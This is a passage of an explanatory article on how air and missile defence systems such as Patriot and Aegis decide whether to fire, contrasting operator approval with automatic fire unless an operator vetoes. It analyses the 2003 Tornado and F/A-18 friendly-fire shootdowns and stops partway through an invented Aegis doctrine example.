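# Fire on Approval or Fire Unless Vetoed: Management by Consent and Management by Exception in Weapon Engagement Modes

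## The two engagement logics and how they differ

Air and missile defence systems shoot down aircraft and missiles that approach a protected site, such as a city, an airfield or a ship. A typical system consists of a radar, a computer, launchers or guns, and a small crew at display screens. The computer tracks the objects the radar detects, sorts them, works out which ones the weapon can reach and prepares the shots. One of two logics then governs whether the weapon fires. Under management by consent, the system fires only if an operator approves. Under management by exception, it fires by itself unless an operator stops it. An operator's inaction therefore prevents the shot under consent and allows it under exception. Some systems offer both logics, and a setting called the engagement mode determines which applies. On Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system, the two settings are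 semi-automatic and automatic.

Early air defence did not need such a setting. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for US Army air defenders, describes gun crews who put up a "curtain of steel" and fired on whatever threatened them, with little coordination between units. Long-range bombers changed this in the mid-1950s. Missiles could reach them but were expensive, so commanders wanted the best-placed unit to fire one missile, or at most two, at each attacker. Friendly fighters were also pursuing the same bombers. Computers were introduced to help coordinate the defence. The Missile Minder command system recommended which unit should take which threat, and its operators could let it generate the commands for the whole battle. Patriot, which the Army fielded in the early 1980s, moved part of that logic into the weapon itself.

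### One engagement, from detection to abort

A hypothetical case shows how the two logics differ. A missile battery guards an airfield near a coast. Its radar detects something flying low over the sea, 30 kilometres away and approaching at 250 metres per second, so it would reach the runway in two minutes. The computer opens a track, its running record of one detected object, and numbers it 41. The track may represent a real object or only radar interference.

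Classification means deciding what kind of object a track is. Track 41 is fast, low and straight, so the computer classifies it as a cruise missile, but a jet flying home at low level would look much the same.

Identification means deciding whether the object is friendly or hostile. The main technical aid is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio query and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft answers with the right code. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Track 41 has not answered, but that is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because neither an enemy missile nor an allied jet with a broken transponder would answer. Crews therefore also use other information, such as flight plans, safe corridors and reports from other radars.

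A unit must also follow the rules of engagement, which are orders from higher command on what it may attack, under which conditions and on whose authority. They might let a battery defend itself but require a distant headquarters to authorize every other shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an engineering psychologist's account of more than 35 years with the Patriot system, notes that the US Air Force held the authority for any Patriot shot, although Army crews operate the launchers. The person at the console may therefore be passing on someone else's permission.

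Suppose the rules allow a shot at track 41, and 20 seconds after the track appears, the computer has chosen a launcher and calculated an intercept. A launch can still stop the threat until it is 10 kilometres away, 80 seconds after the track appeared. The decision window, the time between having a usable track and the last moment for an effective launch, is therefore 80 seconds, of which 60 remain.

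With the battery set to consent, the screen shows a recommendation, and the battery fires a missile only if the operator approves within the next minute. If the operator is on the telephone to headquarters, unsure, or looking at another track, the minute runs out and the battery doesn't fire. With the battery set to exception, the screen shows the same recommendation with a countdown of, say, ten seconds. This is the veto window, the time an operator has to stop a shot that the system has announced or begun. The battery fires unless the operator presses stop in that time, even if the operator is on the telephone.

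After launch, the two cases are the same again. The interceptor steers toward the object for roughly 20 seconds, and the operator can still abort it in flight. Hawley's summary of a Patriot engagement also divides the process into stages (observing, orienting, deciding and acting), and the two modes differ only in the deciding stage.

| What the operator does about track 41 | Management by consent | Management by exception |
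|---|---|---|
| Approves | Missile launches | Missile launches |
| Stops the engagement | No launch | No launch |
| Nothing | No launch | Missile launches |

An alert operator with a firm opinion gets the same result in either mode. The choice matters when the operator is absent, overloaded, undecided or late, because the mode sets the default, which is what the system does if the operator doesn't act in time. The consent default lets track 41 through if it is a missile, while the exception default kills the pilot if it is the jet with the broken transponder. Neither mode makes the track more accurate, so a wrong classification reaches the "decide" step in the same form under both.

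### The terms in the cockpit and the factory

Charles Billings of NASA's Ames Research Center defined both terms for cockpit automation in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). He placed them in the more automated part of a continuum of pilot roles, which runs from flying by hand to leaving the aircraft to operate on its designers' instructions. Under management by consent, the automation works by itself once it has its goals, but it needs the pilot's consent before it begins each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The Airbus A320, for example, would not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Billings knew of no earlier aircraft that worked this way. Under management by exception, the automation can do everything the mission requires and does it unless the pilot objects. Flight management computers of the time could already fly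 a whole route this way, with pilots changing the instructions when, for instance, air traffic control altered the cleared path.

Billings leaned toward management by consent because, he argued, it keeps pilots involved, makes them aware of what the system is about to do, and lets them intervene if the step looks wrong. But he said the consent must be informed, and researchers had yet to work out how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. In the case of track 41, an operator gives informed approval after checking the safe corridors and learning why the computer classified the object as a cruise missile. If the operator presses the button only because it has lit up, the approval is perfunctory, but the launcher responds in the same way. Billings also did not think designers could keep pilots attentive by giving them extra tasks, because pilots resent tasks that serve only to show they are present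 and find ways around them.

One of his examples stretches "consent" too far to be useful for weapons. He remarked that, on a strict reading, even an older aeroplane's yaw damper (a device that automatically stops the nose swinging from side to side) works by consent, because the pilot can switch it off. But a yaw damper keeps working while the pilot does nothing, so it runs by exception. So does any weapon whose crew consented only in the sense that they could in principle have turned it off.

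The use of "exception" as a management term long predates cockpit computers. In *Shop Management*, which dates from 1903, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1911) described the manager of a large business "fairly swamped" by letters and reports, initialling each one in the belief that this kept him in touch. This manager was, more or less, practising perfunctory consent. Taylor's remedy was the "exception principle", under which an assistant would first go through condensed reports and mark whatever departed from past averages or standards, whether especially good or especially bad, leaving the manager free to think about policy.

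*To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods's study of plans for future air traffic control, traces management by exception from Taylor and his contemporaries Towne and Gilbreth to the engineers who developed the theory of supervisory control in the mid-1970s. In supervisory control, a person monitors an automated process and steps in only when needed. The computer took over the assistant's job of sifting the data and flagging anything unusual.

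Management by exception did not transfer entirely smoothly to weapons. Taylor's assistant checked other people's work, but in an automated battery, the computer that prepares the shot also produces most of the information an operator would need to notice that the shot is a mistake. Dekker and Woods define an anomaly as something unexpected in the process being watched, and an exception as a judgment that whoever is handling the process is handling it badly or soon will be. Track 41 is an anomaly, which the computer can easily flag. The exception would be the operator's conclusion that the computer has got track 41 wrong, which the computer does not flag.

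### Levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan's scale

Engineers often place the two logics on a ten-level scale of automation that the American engineer Thomas Sheridan developed in the 1970s. The scale comes from research on the remote control of underwater vehicles, reported in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Hawley and his co-authors brought it into their air-defence primer. The right-hand column below applies the scale to the invented battery.

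| Level | What the computer does | Track 41 at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator works from raw radar returns and aims by hand |
| 2 | Lists every option | The screen shows all launchers that could fire |
| 3 | Narrows the list | The screen shows the best two |
| 4 | Recommends one | The screen shows one launcher; the operator carries out the firing steps |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation if the operator approves | One press fires the missile |
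| 6 | Acts after a limited time for a veto | The missile fires after ten seconds unless the operator presses stop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | The missile fires and the screen then shows the launch |
| 8 | Acts, and informs only on request | The operator has to call up the launch record |
| 9 | Acts, and informs only if its own program calls for it | The launch may never appear on the screen |
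| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the operator | The console has no effect |

Management by consent is level 5 on the scale and management by exception is level 6. If the operator does nothing, the weapon fires at level 6 and above but not at level 5 or below. The difference in workload between the two modes may well be small, since the computer does the same preparation in both.

Level 6 fits weapons imperfectly. Sheridan's wording gives the operator time to object before the action, but some engagements are too fast for a countdown, and the operator can veto only by aborting a missile already in flight. Such a weapon is closer to level 7, except that the operator can still abort. This is still management by exception, but a much weaker form than one that gives ten seconds of warning before launch.

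A single level of automation also rarely describes a whole weapon. Hawley and colleagues report Sheridan's complaint that laymen treat automation as all or nothing, when most systems mix human and computer control. Billings observed the same in aircraft, where a pilot may control the engine thrust by hand while the autopilot holds the course. In the usual air defence mixture, the computer classifies and identifies tracks automatically but needs the operator's approval to fire. The battery is then at level 5 for firing and about level 7 for identification, and an operator who approves a shot because the track is labelled "hostile" has consented to a conclusion that nobody reviewed. A system could also do the reverse, with the crew identifying each track by hand and the computer automatically firing on everything marked hostile. Marking a track hostile is then the decision to fire, whether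 or not the operator thinks of it that way.

Sheridan distinguishes this kind of mixture from a change of mode. In his terms, people and computers share control when they handle different parts of a job at the same time, and trade control when one hands a job over to the other. Hawley and colleagues give an example of trading control, in which a Patriot operator switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode to engage a ballistic missile.

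### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Public debate about weapons mostly uses the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" instead. A human in the loop must act before the weapon can fire, while a human on the loop watches and can step in. For many purposes, the first term matches management by consent and the second management by exception well enough, and Hawley uses them in roughly that sense for Patriot.

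The two engagement logics match official categories only loosely. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) prints the full definition, which expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A battery set to management by exception is therefore an autonomous weapon under the US definition, even with an attentive crew at the console. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the underlying directive within 90 days, so the wording may change. The department's other main category, the semi-autonomous weapon, may engage only targets that an operator has selected. Just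 Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with "in the loop" and operator-supervised weapons with "on the loop".

The correspondence is only rough, because an operator can select targets without approving each shot. The American definition covers selecting a specific group of targets as well as a single one. If an operator selects a formation of six aircraft and the system fires at them one after another, it will fire the second and later missiles unless the operator stops it. The term "on the loop" is also used loosely, both for an operator who has ten seconds to press stop and for a supervisor who learns of the launch as it happens and can do little about it.

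People also tend to apply the loop terms to a product, although the engagement logic depends on how a force operates it. Anduril, an American arms company, marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a complete mission by itself. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator still had to make the final decision on each attack. Its users therefore ran the drone by consent, although it could also run by exception. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Brian Cox on another weapon that can work with a human in, on or out of the loop, "depending on the preference of the operator".

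## How Patriot's two modes work, and the shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery's crew controls the radar and launchers remotely from a truck-mounted shelter called the engagement control station, so nobody works at the radar or launchers during a battle. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual published three years after the Army fielded the system, puts an officer and an enlisted operator at two display consoles. One starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure the battery does not engage friendly aircraft. At battalion headquarters, an officer called the tactical director coordinates up to six batteries from a similar shelter. Each battery's crew selects its engagement mode at the consoles, following the unit's written procedures.

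### What the crew sees and presses

In both modes, the crew works from a ranked list of targets that the Army calls the to-be-engaged queue. During set-up, the crew enters the places it is defending and gives each a priority from 1 to 8. The battery protects itself only if the crew has entered the battery's own position as one of those places. The computer ranks each target by the most important place it threatens. Among targets with the same priority, those a missile can reach soonest come first, unless less than ten seconds remain to launch against another target in time to save the defended place. The computer recalculates the ranking every second, but the list on the screen keeps its old order until the operator presses a switch to refresh it. A blinking track number shows that the order has changed.

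Two times, in seconds, appear beside each target. The time to last launch is how long the crew has left to decide whether to fire. If an aircraft is 90 seconds from an airfield and a missile would need 25 seconds to reach it, the crew has 65 seconds. The meaning of the other figure, the release time, depends on the mode. In semi-automatic, it counts down to the first moment at which a shot has a good chance of hitting. The operator may fire from then until the time to last launch runs out. In automatic, the release time counts down to the launch. An operator who mistakes automatic for semi-automatic could therefore think a zero means they may fire, when the system is about to launch the missile.

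To fire in semi-automatic mode, the operator selects the track on the screen and presses a switch marked ENGAGE. If the order comes from battalion, the tactical director's assistant presses a switch at headquarters and an alert appears at the battery. The battery operator acknowledges it and presses ENGAGE, so the shot needs two people. Headquarters can also approve a target early and leave the timing to the battalion's computer.

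In automatic mode, the computer fires without the crew having to press anything. It engages the target at the top of the queue, or the next one down if it can't engage the first immediately. The operators mostly watch, though they can still order shots by hand. When missiles run low, the computer saves them for the more important targets by applying thresholds that the crew entered earlier, whereas in semi-automatic mode the person choosing the shots has to remember to save them. But in automatic mode the computer does not hold back a shot when it predicts that a hill will hide the target from the radar before the missile arrives. The U.S. Army's manual advised operators to delay such shots, so in this mode they have to notice them in time and stop them.

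### How the crew stops an automatic shot

The crew enters the length of the veto window, called the operator override time, which can be 0 to 30 seconds. A target must spend at least that long on the queue before the computer can fire at it. When the override time is the only thing still delaying a launch, a dash appears in front of the release time. If the override time is zero, the crew may get almost no warning before the computer fires at a target that was already within range when it joined the queue.

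During the window, the operator can put a hold on the target, order a cease-fire against it or change its identity to friend. Just before launch, the computer also sends a final IFF query. A correct encrypted reply cancels the engagement and relabels the track "true friend", while a reply in one of the simpler codes puts the engagement on hold. If the battery's IFF equipment isn't working, the computer skips the check and the launch goes ahead.

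The bluntest way to stop a missile already in flight is to turn off the radar. This destroys every missile the battery has in the air, but the battery also loses every track. Before launch, the computer also rejects an order to engage if no launcher is available, which mattered a great deal in 2003.

### Identification has a separate switch

A second setting, the identification mode, controls how a track gets its label. The crew can combine either identification mode with either engagement mode.

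In automatic identification, the computer keeps a running score for each track. It adds points for evidence that the track is friendly, such as flying in a safe corridor, and subtracts them for evidence that it is hostile, such as entering a prohibited zone or jamming the radar. The Army classified the actual values, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a reply on one of the simpler IFF codes added 10 points, crossing a prohibited zone subtracted 6, and any score of minus 5 or below made a track hostile. A friendly aircraft that crossed the zone would score 4 if its transponder worked, but if the transponder was broken it would score minus 6 and be classed as hostile. The crew cannot change the values, but it can choose between three sets of them, for peacetime, heightened alert and war.

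In manual identification, every track starts as "unknown" and a person assigns the label, but the system still automatically labels a track a "true friend" after a correct encrypted reply. The Army preferred automatic identification, reasoning that the computer was faster and more consistent and freed operators to handle unusual cases.

The system then checks the label against a third setting, the weapons control status, which limits what automatic mode may fire at. The crew or a higher headquarters can apply this status to the battery's whole area or to separate blocks of airspace.

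| Weapons control status | Unknown track | Hostile track |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Automatic fire allowed | Automatic fire allowed |
| Tight | No automatic fire | Automatic fire allowed |
| Hold | No automatic fire | No automatic fire, but an operator may engage by hand |

These settings interact in ways the mode names don't suggest. With manual identification and weapons tight, a battery in automatic mode fires only at tracks a person has marked hostile, so marking a track hostile is in effect the decision to fire. If identification stays manual but the status is weapons free, every new track starts as unknown, and unknown tracks qualify for automatic fire, so the battery could shoot at something nobody has yet tried to identify.

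In the 1987 manual, the same engagement mode applies to every kind of target. Patriot was then a defence against aircraft, and its first upgrades against ballistic missiles came in 1988. (A ballistic missile burns its rocket motor only at the start of its flight and then coasts along an arc.) By 2003 crews seem to have had a separate setting for ballistic missiles. Hawley describes batteries that year in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which implies that a crew could let the system fire at ballistic missiles by itself while still approving shots at aircraft.

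Orders also treated aircraft and missiles differently. Under the U.S. Army's *FM 44-85* (1997), a later Patriot manual, a battalion with a pure ballistic missile mission engaged aircraft only as higher authority directed. This rule protects friendly pilots well as long as the computer classifies their aircraft as aircraft. If it classifies one as a missile, the rules for missiles apply, and the engagement mode may also change.

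The 1997 manual also applies the term "management by exception" one level up, where air battle controllers do not direct every engagement but step in to prevent prohibited ones. A battery in semi-automatic mode could therefore work by consent inside its shelter and by exception in relation to its headquarters. It would fire only if its operator approved the shot and the controller did not veto it.

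### An inheritance from Safeguard

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company took the logic for the automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which was deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard's crew gave approval, and the computer then controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was a reasonable choice for a system built to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. There is little at that altitude to confuse with a warhead, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept a high risk of error.

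Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more crowded air, where the computer is much more likely to misclassify or misidentify a track. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement logic "brittle", meaning that it fails in unusual or ambiguous situations. His main complaint is that the automatic mode is mostly all-or-none. It has few of what he calls decision leverage points, where an operator can influence the engagement logic during a battle.

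Hawley's "all-or-none" complaint is slightly overstated, judging by the 1987 manual. A crew could keep automatic fire out of chosen blocks of airspace, lengthen the override time or hold a single track. But nearly all of these controls either forbade a shot or changed the criteria for a whole area. The manual describes no way to keep automatic fire for one kind of threat while requiring approval for another. A crew could stop a particular mistake only if it already suspected the computer was making one, and the controls did nothing to raise that suspicion. Hawley's complaint is valid on this point.

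Hawley took part in studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. Some in the Army wanted automatic to be the normal mode, but the studies supported the view that it did not suit fighting conventional aircraft. Hawley recalls that units were first instructed not to use it. The automatic mode stayed in the system because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergency.

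The U.S. Army's manual of February 1987 doesn't fit this history very well, because it calls automatic the "preferred engagement mode", citing the expected intensity of future conflicts. The Army may have changed its mind between 1984 and 1987, or the manual may have described a full-scale war while units' own procedures, which decided the mode from day to day, remained stricter. Either way, at least part of the Army officially favoured automatic fire four years before Patriot was first used against a ballistic missile in combat.

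That happened in the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles and Patriot crews switched to automatic because the engagements were too complex and too fast for an operator to control each step. Hawley does not address the long-disputed question of how many Scuds the Patriots stopped. Crews told of near misses with friendly aircraft, which they blamed on classification and identification errors in automatic mode, but no friendly aircraft was lost, and Hawley says the Army came home confident in the system. In 1992 he warned developers and trainers at the Army's air defence school to be cautious with automatic mode, but by his own account the warning had no effect.

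### The Tornado

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of how the Army had designed and tested the system with its users in mind, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the main combat phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles. The other two were friendly fire and killed three aircrew. The 18 percent friendly fire rate alarmed the Army, though 11 engagements are too few to establish a reliable rate. The kind of error is more informative, because in all 11 cases the crews or their computers were engaging something the system had classified as a missile, and none began with the system labelling a friendly aircraft as an enemy aircraft.

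The first friendly aircraft shot down was a Royal Air Force Tornado, returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the published summary of the British board of inquiry, gives the fullest account. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The symbol on the screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, and it had about one minute to decide. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and the navigator.

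The problems began before that minute. The Patriot computer recognized anti-radiation missiles mainly by their flight profile. Its criteria covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The aircraft's transponder had also failed, most likely because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit. It had passed a ground check before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. There were procedures for returning without IFF, but the crew had to know that it was broken to follow them. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, and the board counted this as a contributory factor. But if the whole transponder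 had lost power, it probably would not have responded to a Mode 1 query either.

Finally, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board judged that a wider picture of the air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognize the track as a friendly aircraft with a transponder that wasn't working.

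### Did someone approve the shot?

The accounts disagree or are silent on whether Patriot fired because the crews approved the launches or because they did not veto them. The Ministry of Defence summary states that the crew "launched the missile", and that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command likewise concluded that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of autonomous systems and nuclear stability, more explicitly places humans "in the loop" in both shootdowns, with the final decision to fire. A newspaper report in the AI Incident Database (2004) quotes a British defence source who blamed "human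 intervention and technical failure". The same report calls the choice a "split-second decision", which is hard to reconcile with the board's figure of one minute.

Hawley gives a different impression. He traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. He also writes that a precaution adopted after the Tornado was shot down allowed the system to "remain" in automatic, which suggests the batteries were already in it.

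Some of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous". FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode", which sounds like a computer firing by itself. In the board's summary, the word describes a battery operating without its battalion. A battery could be autonomous in this sense while an operator approved every shot.

The British wording fits management by consent better, because a crew can delay firing only if the launch needs its approval. In automatic mode, the crew would have to stop the shot. But an official might loosely write that a crew "launched" a missile when it had only let the launch go ahead. The board did not list the engagement mode among its eight contributory factors. If the crew could set the mode separately for ballistic missiles and other threats, both versions could be true. The battery could have been in automatic for ballistic missiles while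 an operator fired by hand at the supposed anti-radiation missile. A person most likely approved the shot, but the official accounts never specify the mode.

### Launchers on standby

After the loss of the Tornado, the Army had its batteries put their launchers on standby. Commanders apparently wanted another check before any shot. Hawley, who gives the most detailed account of what came next, explains that the system stayed in automatic mode. It kept classifying and ranking targets but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

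By keeping every launcher on standby, the commanders had in effect added a layer of consent to a system that worked by exception, because nothing could fire until an operator readied a launcher. But this consent applied to a launcher rather than to a specific target. An operator who presses ENGAGE in semi-automatic mode approves one engagement of one track, whereas an operator who readies a launcher in automatic mode approves engaging every track that is eligible then or becomes eligible later, until the launcher returns to standby or runs out of missiles.

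Later in the campaign, electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," to prepare for an engagement, but had not yet ordered one. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become available fired.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, it carries an accurate seeker and destroys its target by hitting it rather than exploding near it. There was no ballistic missile to hit. By Hawley's account, the seeker found a nearby US Navy F/A-18, and the missile destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

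In his 2007 review, Hawley had described the F/A-18 as misclassified. The later version is more specific. A misclassified aircraft can correct the mistake by answering an IFF query. But if the battery was firing at a track that matched no real object, a working transponder on the F/A-18 might not have stopped the launch, because the final query before launch concerns the track the battery is engaging.

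### The order as a mode error

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but has an unintended effect because the system is in another. The tactical director's order closely fits this definition. In semi-automatic mode, it would have brought the launchers to ready, and the battery would have waited for someone to press ENGAGE. Because the battery was in automatic, the order removed the only thing preventing the launch. Hawley writes that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic or forgot in the heat of the moment.

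The standby arrangement made this an easy mistake. While every launcher is on standby, a battery shows a list of targets and doesn't fire, whether it is in automatic or semi-automatic, so crews get no reminder of the mode until a launcher is brought back to ready. The mode was also set at the batteries, while the order came from another shelter. And in ordinary military speech, bringing a weapon to ready only prepares it to fire, but if a battery was in automatic with targets on its list, bringing a launcher to ready caused it to fire.

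The veto window may not have helped much either. In the 1987 design, the override time measures how long a target has been on the queue. If the clock kept running while the launchers were on standby, it could have run out before the director spoke, and a launcher coming to ready would then have fired with no warning period. The 2003 software may have handled this differently, but any system that combines a timed veto with a separate lock on the weapon needs to restart the clock when someone removes the lock.

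The director could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board of inquiry decided that the director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias. To use that last veto, the director would have had to realize that an order to prepare had launched a missile, and then conclude that the ballistic missile on the screen did not exist, all within the interceptor's flight time. Hawley also doubted that the launch crew knew for certain it had engaged the F/A-18, since the system had shown the target as a ballistic missile.

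His account conflicts with the one in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, which says people made the final decision in this shootdown as well as in the first. The director's order triggered the launch, as consent would have, but the director didn't know it would and so had not consented to the shot. Someone looking only at the sequence of events could still reasonably say that a human was in the loop, because the order came immediately before the launch.

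### How much the mode explains

The battery that shot down the Tornado would probably have fired in either mode. If an operator approved the shot, automatic fire would almost certainly have killed the same two men, because the battery's crew was convinced that a missile was coming at it and would have had no reason to veto. If the system fired automatically, requiring approval would probably have changed little, because the crew had a hostile symbol on the screen, no IFF reply and rules that allowed the shot, and the Army had trained it to engage early and trust the system.

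Management by consent might have saved the Tornado if the crew had hesitated, because Patriot would have held fire until they approved. The board believed that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. But nothing in the board's account suggests that the crew was in doubt. A correct classification would have made far more difference, because the crew would then have had no case for firing in self-defence against an anti-radiation missile.

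The mode explains more of the F/A-18's loss. If the batteries had been in semi-automatic, the director's order to ready the launchers would not have launched anything, even with the same false track. That would have gained some time, though perhaps not enough. The director was preparing to engage what looked like a ballistic missile, and might well have ordered the batteries to fire if the false track had stayed on the screen for a few more seconds. The false track was also necessary for the loss, because without it the queue would have held no target and readying the launchers would have been harmless in either mode.

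Misclassification, including the false track, was therefore necessary for both shootdowns, while the automatic mode was clearly necessary only for the timing of the second. The Army had warning of the problem. When Hawley reviewed Patriot's test reports, he found that its automated engagement logic had sometimes misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests. Software upgrades did not fully fix the fault, and information about it did not reach the crews' training or procedures. Many users still believed that the system could not confuse an aircraft with a ballistic or anti-radiation missile. This belief made both defaults less safe than they looked, because an operator who thinks such a mistake is impossible has little reason to withhold approval or use a veto.

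## How warships set the logic by rule: Aegis doctrine and Phalanx

On a US Navy ship with the Aegis combat system, the crew writes many of the conditions for automatic fire, whereas Patriot's designers settled most of them long before any battery went to war. Aegis entered service in 1983 and links a ship's radar to its missiles and other weapons. Its central computer follows doctrine statements, which are if-then rules for treating tracks that meet set conditions. One statement can let the ship fire at low-flying missiles unless somebody stops it, while another can require approval before the ship fires at aircraft.

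### Writing a doctrine statement

*Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (Calfee, 2003), a thesis by a serving naval officer, lists five types of doctrine statement. Three only manage the radar picture, and two fire weapons. IFF statements make the ship query aircraft automatically within ranges and bearings the crew has chosen. Identification statements label a track by its altitude, speed, course and similar properties, and crews typically use them to pick out airliners, which fly predictably. Drop-track statements delete radar clutter before it reaches the screens. The two weapon types are Auto-Standard Missile and Auto-Special, and the crew writes their conditions to describe a track that is hostile, dangerous and about to threaten the ship.

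The types of statement can also work together. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that an identification statement can automatically label a track "hostile" based on the track's location, speed, course and IFF reply. If a weapons statement then tests for that label, the ship can go from detection to launch without anyone examining the track.

Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, gives the fullest public account of how crews use these rules. Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch. Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors considers the likely missions, the intelligence and the region, then drafts rules for the captain to approve. A ship bound for the Persian Gulf might carry different rules from one bound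 for the western Pacific, because Iranian and Chinese missiles differ. The crew can store the rules singly or in packages and activate them within seconds.

Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, but the captain can delegate this authority in advance, in writing, to the tactical action officer, who directs combat during a watch. Galluch told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing the Gulf for months without activating weapons doctrine, as long as it was written, tested and ready.

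Crews sort their doctrine statements by how busy they expect to be. They use non-saturation doctrine when they can examine each threat carefully, and saturation doctrine when an attack has more missiles than they can handle. The watch team has ten or twelve people. Galluch thought manual control worked well against one or two missiles, but less well if the same people were also directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats.

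### What the settings mean

Scharre gives four settings for an engagement, and in three of them the ship doesn't fire until a person acts.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the object | Works out the shot and fires | Consent |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the shot | Decides and fires | Consent |
| Auto SM | Does more of the preparation | Presses the fire button | Consent |
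| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the conditions | Can stop the engagement | Exception |

The word "auto" therefore doesn't reliably indicate which logic a mode follows. Auto SM, named for the Standard Missile, the ship's main weapon against aircraft, is automatic only up to the last step. It corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan's scale. Auto-Special is closer to level 7 than level 6, since Scharre describes no countdown like Patriot's operator override time.

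The sources differ over Semi-Auto. Calfee doesn't list it among the types of doctrine, and neither do Kahn and colleagues, who cite his thesis. They match Auto SM with Patriot's semi-automatic mode and Auto-Special with its automatic mode. Scharre wrote 15 years after Calfee, so the Navy may have added or renamed a setting in between. Or Calfee may have left Semi-Auto out because it does too little to count as weapons doctrine. The disagreement doesn't affect the default, because Scharre, like Kahn and colleagues, treats Auto-Special as the only setting in which the system fires if no one intervenes.

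Scharre watched a crew demonstrate all four settings in a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute from order to launch. Semi-Auto took less than half as long, and Auto-Special launched the missiles within a few seconds. For a single target, a trained crew working by consent was at most tens of seconds slower than Auto-Special.

### The firing key

Every weapon on the ship also depends on a physical lock called the Fire Inhibit Switch. When the key is in the switch but not turned, a red light shows and the weapons have no firing voltage, regardless of any software command. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and makes the weapons live. Removing the key disables them.

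The switch lets a crew test its rules safely. When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew activates the doctrine with the key at red and watches for any local traffic or clutter that would have triggered a launch. If a statement would have triggered a launch against a scheduled airliner, the crew can rewrite it before it does any harm.

In the Auto-Special demonstration, Scharre noticed that the key was still at red when the simulated threat appeared. Galluch ordered the tactical action officer to turn it to green, the system fired, and the officer immediately turned it back to red. In another run, the crew let the system fire and then pressed an abort button to destroy the missile in flight.

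This arrangement closely resembles Patriot's in 2003, when launchers were held on standby, because in both systems removing a general lock allows automatic fire at any eligible track. The Patriot tactical director gave the order to remove the lock without realizing this, whereas Galluch's crew turned the key in order to fire, having activated the doctrine themselves a few minutes earlier in the same room. For a single target, the key made Auto-Special close to management by consent.

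That protection would be weaker in a real saturation attack. The crew in the simulator faced one track at a time and could return the key to red after each launch. With missiles arriving from several directions, the officer would probably have to leave the key at green, and the ship would fire at every track that met the conditions, including any that appeared after the key was turned.

### A missile and an airliner under the same rule

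Suppose a destroyer is patrolling 60 kilometres off a hostile coast, and its captain has approved the following statement. The numbers are invented.

*If a track is within 25 kilometres, on a bearing between 020 and 110 degrees, below 1,000 feet, faster than 450 knots and heading within 10 degrees of the ship, and has given no friendly or civilian IFF reply, then fire two missiles at it.*

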